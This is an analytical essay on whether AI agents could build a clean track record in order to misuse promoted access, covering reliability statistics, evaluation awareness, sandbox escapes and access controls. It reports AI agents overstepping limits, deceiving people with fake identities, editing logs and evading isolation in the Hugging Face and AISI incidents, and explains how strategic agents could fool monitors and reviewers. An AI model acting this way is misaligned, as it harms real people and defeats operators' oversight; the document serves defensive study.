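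Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish failure rates this low. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written versions of a program and assuming they will fail independently, because in experiments such programs had failed together more often than independence would predict.

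In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year, Littlewood and Strigini express the limit differently. If someone has no strong opinion about a system before it starts work, and it then runs for some period without failing, they should give it only about even odds of getting through another period of the same length. By the same reasoning, an agent that had completed 500 tasks without a failure would have roughly a 50% chance of completing the next 500 without one, and about a 5% chance of completing the next 10,000.

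Most operators would consider this too pessimistic, and they may be right. But any greater confidence must come from something besides the record, such as tests of the model or knowledge of how it works. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that extreme confidence in a system has to come largely from such evidence, because a record of realistic length can't supply it.

Unlike with aircraft computers, developers can run huge numbers of AI agents. A million copies of an agent would accumulate 3 billion hours of work in about four months. This makes low bounds on the rate of ordinary errors much more realistic than they seemed in 1993. But someone would still have to check each of those hours for failures, which no human team could do. The copies also share their flaws, so if a flaw appears only after a certain date or event, every copy could have a perfect record until then.

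### Three kinds of agent

All of this assumes failures happen at a steady rate. A strategic agent doesn't fail that way, because it chooses when to misuse its access and may gain by waiting.

Suppose an operator thinks a new agent is 78% likely to be reliable, 20% likely to be careless and 2% likely to be strategic. A reliable agent never fails. A careless one makes an error on 1% of its tasks. A strategic one behaves exactly like a reliable one until it gets the access it wants. After a clean record, the operator can update these probabilities with Bayes' rule by multiplying each one by the chance that an agent of that type would have produced the record, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

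| Clean tasks | Reliable | Careless | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 89.3% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| 500 | 97.3% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 97.5% | Almost 0% | 2.5% |

A careless agent has only a 0.7% chance of completing 500 tasks without an error, so a clean record of that length nearly rules out carelessness. The chance of an ordinary error on the next task falls from 0.2% to less than 0.002%.

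The probability that the agent is strategic rises slightly over the same 500 tasks because the clean record makes the careless type less likely, which raises the probability of both other types. The odds of reliable to strategic stay at 39 to 1 because both types were certain to produce a clean record. A record can separate two types of agent only if they would have behaved differently while building it. Another 4,500 clean tasks make almost no difference to these probabilities.

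This matters most when the operator is deciding whether to promote the agent. Suppose an ordinary error costs $1,000 and a betrayal after the promotion would cost $10 million. The 500 clean tasks reduce the expected cost of errors over the next 500 from $1,000 to about $8, but the expected cost of betrayal rises from $200,000 to $250,000. An operator who looked only at errors would wrongly conclude that the record had removed nearly all of the risk.

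The 2% is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure. If it were one in a million, a clean record would leave it at about one in a million, and the operator could reasonably ignore the risk. The example shows that an operator who is worried about strategic agents on the first day should be about as worried after 500 clean tasks, but it doesn't show that such agents are common enough to worry about.

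But a strategic agent might imitate a reliable one imperfectly. If it gave itself away on one task in 1,000, the probability that the agent is strategic would fall to about 1.5% after 500 clean tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if the operator would recognise a slip as more than a mistake.

### When a record is evidence about strategy

Clean records are still useful. Careless and accidental insiders cause more incidents than malicious ones, according to surveys cited by Nurse and colleagues, and the same may well be true of AI agents. A record is often the best evidence an operator has about ordinary errors, because it comes from the operator's own tasks and systems. An operator that ignored records would have to rely more on the developer's tests and promises.

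A record can also be evidence about strategic behaviour if the agent has already had opportunities as tempting as those the new access would bring. Suppose ten of the 500 tasks in the example gave the agent such an opportunity, and the operator would have noticed any misuse. The value of the record then depends on how likely a strategic agent would have been to take each opportunity.

| Chance that a strategic agent takes each opportunity | Probability that the agent is strategic after refusing all ten |
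|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.0025% |

Resisting ten real temptations can therefore be stronger evidence of honesty than completing thousands of routine tasks. But it is hard to know what would have tempted the agent. In the earlier worked example, the agent's restraint at level 2 would have looked like honesty, but it was waiting for a larger prize at level 3. A refusal is stronger evidence if the agent had no reason to expect a better opportunity later.

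For a clean record to be evidence that an agent won't misuse its access, the agent must also have believed it could misuse it without being caught. Conduct under full review is a good guide to ordinary errors, because an AI that misreads a photograph will misread it whether or not a doctor checks the result. But a strategic agent might behave differently once the doctor stops checking. An operator could stage a tempting opportunity while secretly watching, but this works only if the agent doesn't recognise the test.

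The conduct of other copies of the same model is also evidence. When an operator is deciding whether to let an agent release software, a year in which other copies held that power without misusing it is more relevant than 500 small fixes by the agent itself. This evidence is strongest when the copies had similar instructions and an equally valuable target, and when their operators would have detected and reported any misuse.

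Even a huge shared record may contain relatively few cases of this kind. Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If someone had checked the whole sample and found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million for actions in general, but only about one in 2,700 for irreversible ones.

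## Could an AI agent build trust in order to misuse it, and has one done so?

Nobody appears to have documented an AI agent that decided by itself to build a clean record so that it could misuse its access later. Researchers have seen AI models show most of the abilities such a plan would need, but in different models, and usually for hours or days rather than months. An agent would need five things:

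- an aim that persists from one session to the next
- memory, or coordination between copies, to carry the plan forward
- a way to recognise when the stakes are real
- restraint until then
- a record good enough to earn the access it wants

### Who holds the aim?

A model could acquire a harmful aim during training or while it works, without anyone intending it. A developer or operator could also give it one, as with the planted agent described earlier.

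Building trust in order to misuse it is much easier if a person, rather than the agent, intends the misuse. That person can remember the plan, check that the target is real and decide when to act, while the agent only has to do good work until its instructions change. Training can also give a model harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition is met. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but that rating covers Anthropic's own models, not an agent that a contractor brings into a client's network.

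A model that acquired its aim without anyone's help would have to meet all five requirements itself.

### An aim that lasts

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how many hours a skilled human would need. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

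These time horizons measure skill, but they don't measure whether an agent can keep the same goal across sessions. Earning a promotion might take a year of fairly easy work, well within the model's abilities. Keeping the same goal for that long would be harder, because new sessions start with new instructions.

Agents can persist in pursuing an aim within a session. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to pass a cybersecurity test in which each had to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many continued for days after finding the answer because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they found it. But their aim came from a test OpenAI had set, and it gave an agent no reason to do anything after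 its run ended.

The broadest claim about motive comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports the conclusion that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing about it. This is worrying, but starting such a deployment takes much less persistence than working honestly for a year before misusing access.

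### Memory and coordination between copies

Operators often give agents memory because it makes them more useful. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of what agents will do without memory.

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work in isolation. On 12 May 2026, during training, one of them left a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training in which it had allowed agents to work together, and that agents often left the first note as a reminder to themselves. In early July the company rebuilt the system that held the messages, erasing them. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

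METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that started the board passed its research to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer later directed much of the work. Some agents risked failing their own test to learn something useful for the rest.

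A plan can therefore pass from one agent to another without any single agent remembering all of it. The agents coordinated poorly, though. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. They also took on one another's goals rather uncritically. One stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems, and another then gave the go-ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

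A group whose views shift this easily might struggle to keep a secret aim for a year. It could also pick up a bad aim from a single member, which is a different problem from every copy acquiring that aim in training.

### Telling a test from the real thing

A strategic agent has to behave well in tests and misbehave only when it would gain something real. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, would help it do this.

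The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without knowing whether it is. The 96% could come from a model that is good at spotting tests or from one that is suspicious of everything, depending on how often the model has the same thought in real work. Take two invented rates. If the model had the thought in 90% of its real work, the thought would be only 1.07 times as likely in a test as in real use, which would make it almost useless as a guide. If the rate were 10%, the thought would be 9.6 times as likely in a test,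 and a strategic agent could rely on it much more.

Anthropic looked for the effect inside the model, using tools that read its internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a blogger writing as cheema, reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair because a model that suspects a test might become more careful, or might decide that nothing it does matters.

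A small experiment found the first of these effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the older Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%.

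The experiment took a couple of days, the comparison used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line also told the model that it was being tested, whereas a strategic agent would have to work this out. Still, the drop is large, and this kind of difference between observed and unobserved conduct would make a clean record misleading.

Some models make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of an exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) studied this in Claude Mythos 5 after the incident described below. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

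An agent that mistakes real targets for simulated ones would make a poor infiltrator, because it would probably misbehave in a test and get caught. It can still do a lot of damage before then.

### Holding back

Anthropic's own tests suggest that Mythos 5.2 is far more restrained than Mythos 5. The company put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

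This improvement could come from better training, or from the model getting better at recognising when it is being watched. Anthropic acknowledged that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. It still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on Anthropic's report.

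A rough calculation suggests that better training is at least part of the explanation. In peralice's experiment, telling the model about the test cut cheating about fivefold. If suspecting a test had reduced the sandbox behaviour just as much, the rate without that suspicion would be about 15%, still well below 39%. The two tests differ too much for the 15% to be a reliable estimate.

AISI instead tested how well models can escape a sandbox when told to try. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures. In the weakest simulated sandbox, with its safeguards switched off, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without triggering the monitor 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models succeeded in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor was given only the model's actions, not its written reasoning, and it caught nearly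 all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

A patient agent would also have to keep its plan out of text that others might read. Many current models reason in text before they act, and monitors often read that reasoning. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

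Planning in secret for a year would be much harder than any of this. The tests also measure whether a model takes an immediate opportunity or can hide something on request. To test for patience, researchers would have to offer a model a small opportunity now and a better one after a period of good behavior, then see whether it waits. The agents known to have misbehaved most seriously did not wait. This may partly be because impatient agents are the easiest to catch.

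### Earning a record, or borrowing one

An agent with no harmful aim can build a track record quickly. In two weeks of February 2026, an AI agent using the name "Kai Gritun" opened 103 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, across 95 software repositories. Maintainers accepted some of the changes, and the agent then cited those as credentials.

Nobody has shown that this was malicious. A person looking for freelance work might do much the same, though more slowly than the agent, which made more than seven proposals a day. The agent averaged barely more than one proposal per repository, so few maintainers could have got to know it. It did gain a reputation it could show to strangers. A maintainer who sees a list of accepted changes may not ask how small they were, or notice that they all date from the same fortnight.

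Kai Gritun therefore shows that an agent can build the kind of record that earns trust, and can use it. Building such a record is one of the five requirements, and perhaps the easiest, since people build agents to do good work. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, so newer agents should be able to build a record faster.

In May 2026 an agent got questionable code accepted into the Linux distribution Fedora by using an established contributor's account rather than building a track record of its own. The contributor said the account had been compromised. The motive is still unknown.

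In the Fedora case, a person had earned the trust. Someone who can take over a trusted account gets the benefit of years of good conduct within hours, so building trust slowly makes sense only when stealing or borrowing it is harder.

### The August 2026 disclosure

The most serious case of an AI agent trying to win trust for a harmful purpose happened during a government test. AISI disclosed it on 4 August 2026 in its *Incident Report*.

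AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where agents practise attacks. The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

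On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed every run, a total of 212,840 messages according to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

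| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one effort by a Mythos 5 agent that ran for 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for names from the test's fictional network and happened to find a real, unrelated open-source project. It wrongly concluded that planting harmful code in this project would give it access to the simulated network. It then researched the project's maintainers and proposed a change that contained a plausible bug fix along with the harmful code.

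A student at the University of Texas at Dallas, Sinan Can Demir, spotted the problem and warned the maintainer. The agent argued with him in public and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also invented a second identity and posed as an ordinary user of the software who had independently reviewed the change and found it safe. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and that with two accounts against him he began to doubt his conclusion. He tested the code in isolation and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change and closed the request.

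The agent also messaged real people to try to persuade them to run harmful code or accept the change. Elsewhere in the exercise, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. After GitHub suspended one account, an agent appealed while posing as a human.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect on real systems. It also admitted that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped the agents.

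AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent trying to finish its task. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the situation as real and sometimes as part of the test.

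In October, AISI (2026) followed this up with an investigation of how alignment failures had contributed. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states in its reasoning that everything is simulated. This seems right, because the model had poor reasons for believing that.

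### Was this trust-building?

The Mythos 5 agent clearly used tactics that make a maintainer trust a stranger, offering something useful and producing a second opinion in its favour. The XZ Utils attacker probably used invented supporters in the same way, but they also submitted apparently good patches for more than two years.

The agent in AISI's test had no such record. It didn't behave well for a time to gain access; its bug fix and its harmful code arrived together, and the whole attempt took less than a day and a half. "Manufactured endorsement" describes the attempt better than patient record-building. The agent was pursuing the task AISI had given it, but by means AISI did not want.

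This is only partly reassuring. In the economic models, an enemy has to wait because only conduct builds trust, but an agent can skip the wait if maintainers count an invented reviewer as evidence. Gooding points out that maintainers routinely judge a proposal by contributor history and community feedback, and that an agent could generate both. Inventing a colleague would be harder inside a company. But an agent might not need to if other agents review its work, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident often accepted what their peers told them.

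The Hugging Face agents also looked for ways to alter the logs of their work, and logs that an agent can edit are poor evidence of what it did. METR found false entries in about 7% of the logs it evaluated, all on a small scale.

| Case | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Kai Gritun, February 2026 | A record gathered quickly and used as a credential | Any sign of a harmful aim |
| Fedora, May 2026 | Access gained through an established record | A record of the agent's own, and a known motive |
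| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Shared memory and coordination between agents | Good conduct that earned access, and an aim beyond the test |
| AISI's exercise, July 2026 | Deception of real people to win approval | Patience, and an aim beyond the task |

### Why is there no documented case?

The simplest explanation is that no AI agent has tried it, and there is some direct evidence for this. METR had about 1,300 logs from the Hugging Face incident that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and the agents were very frank in them. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. If agents like these had been behaving well elsewhere to earn access for later misuse, some of them would probably have written that down too. The shared aim METR found was to fool the scoring system.

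This evidence has limits. METR was investigating a break-in and was not looking for agents that were still behaving well. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it describes as "often-unreliable". Written reasoning will also become less informative if models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

There may not have been enough time, either. Few organisations have trusted AI agents with valuable access for as long as the XZ attack took. Developers also replace models quickly. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 by November. If a model acquired a secret aim, the aim would have to survive in its successor or in notes that the successor found and acted on. A person who plants an agent doesn't have this problem, because they keep the same aim when the model changes. The first real case may therefore be one that a human planned, and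 investigators might record it as an ordinary cyberattack.

A patient agent would also be very hard to recognise, even after it had acted. An investigator would have to show that the earlier good conduct was part of the plan, and that the agent hadn't changed or fallen under someone else's control. The evidence would probably have to come from the agent's written reasoning, saved notes or internal activity, which outsiders rarely get to see.

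Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes a similar distinction about the company's own models. It says they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning present across most situations. For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which would include a strategic agent's, it claims only that the expected harm is low. Anthropic acknowledges as limitations of its argument that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

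The lack of a documented case is therefore reasonable evidence that today's models do not often form such plans, at least when their reasoning is open to inspection, but it is weak evidence about any particular agent with a good record. A maintainer would have seen the same 103 pull requests from Kai Gritun if someone had intended all along to use the resulting trust for an attack.

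## Which access controls still work on an agent that has earned trust?

Access controls still work on an agent that has earned trust if they are as strict with it as with a new agent. A strategic agent can't loosen these controls by behaving well. For example, a bank vault that needs two keys still needs both when the manager has thirty years' service, which protects the bank whether or not the manager is honest. If controls relax as trust grows, a strategic agent can behave well until they do.

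| Control | What it does | Does it depend on trusting the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives an account only the access its current task requires | No, unless managers widen the task as a reward |
| Short-lived credentials | Make access expire with the task | No |
| Separate identities | Give each agent its own account, so that logs show what it did | No, but they stop nothing by themselves |
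| Separation of duties | Requires a second party for any sensitive action | No, but the second party must be independent |
| Harm ceilings | Limit the damage one action can do | No |
| Risk scoring | Tightens access when behaviour looks unusual | Yes |
| Tapering review | Checks less of the work as the record grows | Yes |

Risk scoring and review that tapers off as an agent earns trust are still worth having, because they help with careless and hijacked agents. But an operator can't count on them against an agent that is waiting to be trusted before it misuses its access.

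### Where the rules come from

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sets out the rule of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job needs. The rule is meant mainly to limit the damage when a program goes wrong by accident. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. Neither benefit depends on how well a program has behaved so far.

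The same paper recommends that systems check every access. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save effort, because the facts behind it may have changed. An approval that an agent earned before its developer updated the model is one such result.

They also recommended locks that need two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust could open them. David Clark and David Wilson developed a commercial version of this idea in 1987. They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy, and they took their remedy from accounting. One employee orders the goods, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment. An employee who invents an order can't get it paid without help, because the records won't match.

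Clark and Wilson knew that separation of duties fails if employees conspire. One of their suggestions was to choose participants at random, so that conspirators could succeed only by chance. Random selection works less well if every possible participant is a copy of the same AI model.

### One request to release software

Suppose the coding agent described at the start asks to release a new version of a payments library. An operator using all of these controls might handle the request as follows.

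1. The agent signs in with its own account, not an engineer's, so the logs will show which of them made the request.
2. The release system checks that the agent's current task includes releasing this library. The agent has no access to the company's other products or its customer database.
3. The system issues a credential that works once, for this version only, and expires after 15 minutes.
4. A reviewer who did not write the code examines exactly what will go out. The system won't release anything without that approval.
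5. The new version goes to 1% of customers for a day before everyone else gets it.

Suppose the agent has put something harmful in the library. The sign-in succeeds because this is the right agent, the permission check succeeds because releasing the library is its job, and the credential is valid. These controls keep the agent away from everything except this one library, but none of them examines the code. Only the reviewer can stop the release. If the reviewer misses the problem, the staged release limits the damage, provided the harm shows up within a day.

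Least privilege is weakest when an agent's legitimate job requires dangerous access. For example, an operator can't remove release permissions from an agent whose job is to release software.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes, 1% of those changes get past both. But suppose the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses 80% of what the first missed. Then 8% get past both, which is hardly better than the 10% that get past one reviewer.

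The table extends this example to other second reviewers. The figures for tired people come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and 5% late in a long session. Their job was different from a code reviewer's, so these rows are only illustrations.

| Second reviewer | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Harmful changes that get past both |
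|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| Independent and equally good | 10% | 1% |
| Independent but much worse | 50% | 5% |
| A copy of the first | 80% | 8% |
| A person approving many requests | 86.4% | 8.6% |
| The same person, late in a long session | 95% | 9.5% |

A mediocre second reviewer with different blind spots is more useful than an excellent copy. In this example, anyone who independently catches more than 20% of harmful changes is better than the copy, though a person who has approved requests all afternoon may not catch that many.

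The 80% figure may also be too optimistic for deliberate misuse. It describes two reviewers that overlook the same mistakes, but models from one developer can also share dispositions. A copy that shared the author's misaligned goal might recognise the harmful change and approve it anyway.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Nadella, who runs Microsoft, recommends that no model be responsible for verifying its own work, and warns that using models to watch other models can produce "nested black boxes". Using a reviewer from a different developer should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Writing programs separately didn't guarantee it either in the experiments that Butler and Finelli discussed.

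An operator can plant known faults to measure how often two reviewers miss the same ones. If both miss the same two out of 200, they are behaving roughly as if they were independent. If both miss the same 16, the second reviewer adds very little. This tests only the kinds of fault that the operator thought to plant.

Repeated attempts make the difference larger. An agent that submits ten harmful changes has about a 10% chance of getting at least one past independent reviewers, but about a 57% chance of getting one past the copy. A rejected change that looks deliberate should lead to an investigation and a suspension of the agent's access, because an agent that can keep submitting harmful changes will eventually succeed.

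People would review requests more carefully if they had fewer of them. About 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible. Requiring approval only for such actions would cut 1,000 requests to about eight, few enough for a person to check properly. The drawback is that an irreversible leak may come at the end of many steps that nobody thought worth checking.

### When nobody enforces the second approval

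Many organisations have suffered an attack despite having a rule about second approvals, or at least a record of changes. *Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008) examined 15 cases in which insiders used programming to do harm, out of more than 200 cases in CERT's database at the time. Only two of the insiders were programmers. Five were system administrators, and the others included managers, consultants, students and a salesman.

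An IT manager at a state agency disabled a single line of code that notified the security office whenever someone used a certain function, then committed fraud undetected for more than two years. A system administrator disappointed with his bonus used his company's ordinary software distribution system to send out destructive code, which wiped 10 billion files and disabled almost 2,000 head-office servers.

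Cappelli and colleagues think controls on software changes might have exposed the harmful code in all 15 cases before it went into use. Some organisations already had tools that tracked changes to critical software, but either the tools let people release software without approval from a trusted second person, or nobody checked the logs for unauthorised changes.

The claim about all 15 cases seems overstated. In one, a salesman installed a virus that recorded colleagues' keystrokes, and a rule about software releases would probably not have stopped him. The claim is much more convincing for the state agency, where a second person would have had to approve the removal of a security alert.

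Separation of duties needs separate identities. In another case, a programmer submitted harmful code from his boss's computer, under his boss's username. The code started disrupting customers' communications five months after he had left the company. If an agent works through an engineer's account, a system that requires two different accounts can't distinguish the engineer approving the agent's work from the agent approving its own.

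### How access spreads

Temporary credentials prevent the simplest form of privilege creep, because permissions that expire can't pile up. But if managers keep adding duties to a coding agent's standing instructions, each new credential will still cover more than the last, and the system will record each one as the minimum the task requires.

The number of people who can direct an agent may also grow. Microsoft (2026) warns that staff often share an agent with their whole organisation because it is fast and easy. The agent's permissions don't change, but people who don't need them can now use them through the agent, as can an attacker who has taken over a junior employee's account.

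Agents can pass access to each other too. Suppose the coding agent asks a database agent to fetch customer records that only the database agent is allowed to see, for use in a test. If the database agent checks only its own permissions, it will give the coding agent the records. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the request comes from another agent instead of an attacker.

The usual remedy is to allow an action only if everyone in the chain has permission for it, including the person who started the task. Any access that one agent gives another should be narrower than the first agent's own and expire no later. Even then, agents may be able to do things together that none of them can do alone. For example, if one agent may read customer records and another may send email outside the company, together they can leak the records. The operator therefore has to set limits for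 the group as well as for each agent.

Cutting off agents is harder when they belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations follow shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. An operator can cut off its own agent in all three, but it can cut off every agent involved only in a system it governs alone.

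### The Hugging Face intrusion

All these controls depend on an agent staying within its permissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI, an internal research model was responsible for much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' true abilities.

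The agents took access that nobody had given them. Nobody had promoted them for good behaviour, so they did not betray earned trust, and a rule limiting promotions would have made no difference. OpenAI had already set limits, but their enforcement failed.

OpenAI concluded that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. Three independent controls that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once 0.1% of the time, but if the same weakness causes every failure, that rises to 10%.

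The agents also used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed. Those credentials would have been useless if they had expired, so short-lived credentials protect an organisation from other people's agents as well as its own.

Separate identities did not help Hugging Face work out who had attacked it, however. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. An agent's account identifies it to the operator that issued the account, but outsiders may have no way to look it up.

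Earlier that month, the agents had compromised the internal system that held their messages and caused an outage. Rebuilding the system stopped them only briefly. The company first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This affects what an operator does next, because fixing a weakness in a system doesn't change an agent's tendency to look for another one.

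### Raising access without rewarding patience

A strategic agent waits to misuse its access because a clean record will earn it more valuable access. An operator can reduce that reward by deciding in advance how much access a clean record can earn, based on the harm each kind of access could do. These are possible limits for the coding agent.

| Access | Harm from one bad action | What a clean record can buy | What it can't buy |
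|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting changes | Wasted time | Fewer checks | An end to all checks |
| Merging small fixes | A fault in a test version | Review of a sample instead of every fix | An end to sampling |
| Releasing to 1% of customers | Damage to a small group | A faster review | Release without a second approver |
| Releasing to all customers | Damage to every customer | Nothing by itself | Release without a staged trial and a second approver |

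An agent's good record still saves reviewers a great deal of routine work, but it never removes the last check on an action that could be disastrous. This approach resembles the cap on access in the earlier economic example, which limited what an agent could gain from misuse, regardless of its goals.

*Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) makes a similar distinction between capability and delegated authority. An analyst doesn't get signing rights over a company's treasury account just for being brilliant. Companies do give senior people more authority, partly because of their track records, but many still require a second signature on large payments, however senior the first signatory is.

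Elevated access should also expire unless someone renews it. At renewal, the manager should ask whether the agent still needs the access rather than whether it has misbehaved. An agent that hasn't released anything for three months can then lose its release permission without anyone accusing it of misbehavior.

Sampling should never fall to zero, because unchecked work adds no trials to the rule of three. However, a small sample is weak protection against a single act. If reviewers check 5% of an agent's actions at random and recognise 90% of the misuse they see, they have only a 4.5% chance of catching one harmful action, but about a 99% chance of catching at least one of 100. Sampling therefore suits small harms that add up, but reviewers should check every action that could be ruinous the first time.

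When an agent with elevated access gets a model update, it should go back to an earlier, more closely reviewed level of access. An operator can automate this by tying permissions to both the agent's account and a specific model version, so that they lapse when the version changes. If the new model needs 500 checked tasks to requalify and does 50 a day, it will work under closer review for ten days. This delay is a significant drawback when developers release new models every few months.

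### How fast can an operator withdraw access?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. Training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

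The 35 seconds are measured from when someone gives the order to stop. The agent also keeps running while people notice the problem and decide what to do. If that takes an hour, cutting the halt from ten minutes to 35 seconds shortens the total from 70 minutes to a little over 60. OpenAI's automatic stop may therefore matter more than the 35-second halt, because it removes the wait for a human decision.

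A halt mechanism may also fail when an operator needs it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports such a failure in a separate incident that September, two months before OpenAI published the 35-second figure. Operators should practise stopping their agents under realistic conditions.

To withdraw an agent's access, the operator must stop the model and cancel its credentials, any access it passed to other agents, and any scheduled tasks or accounts it created. Some results can't be withdrawn. If the coding agent has already sent a harmful release to every customer, stopping the agent leaves the release on their machines.

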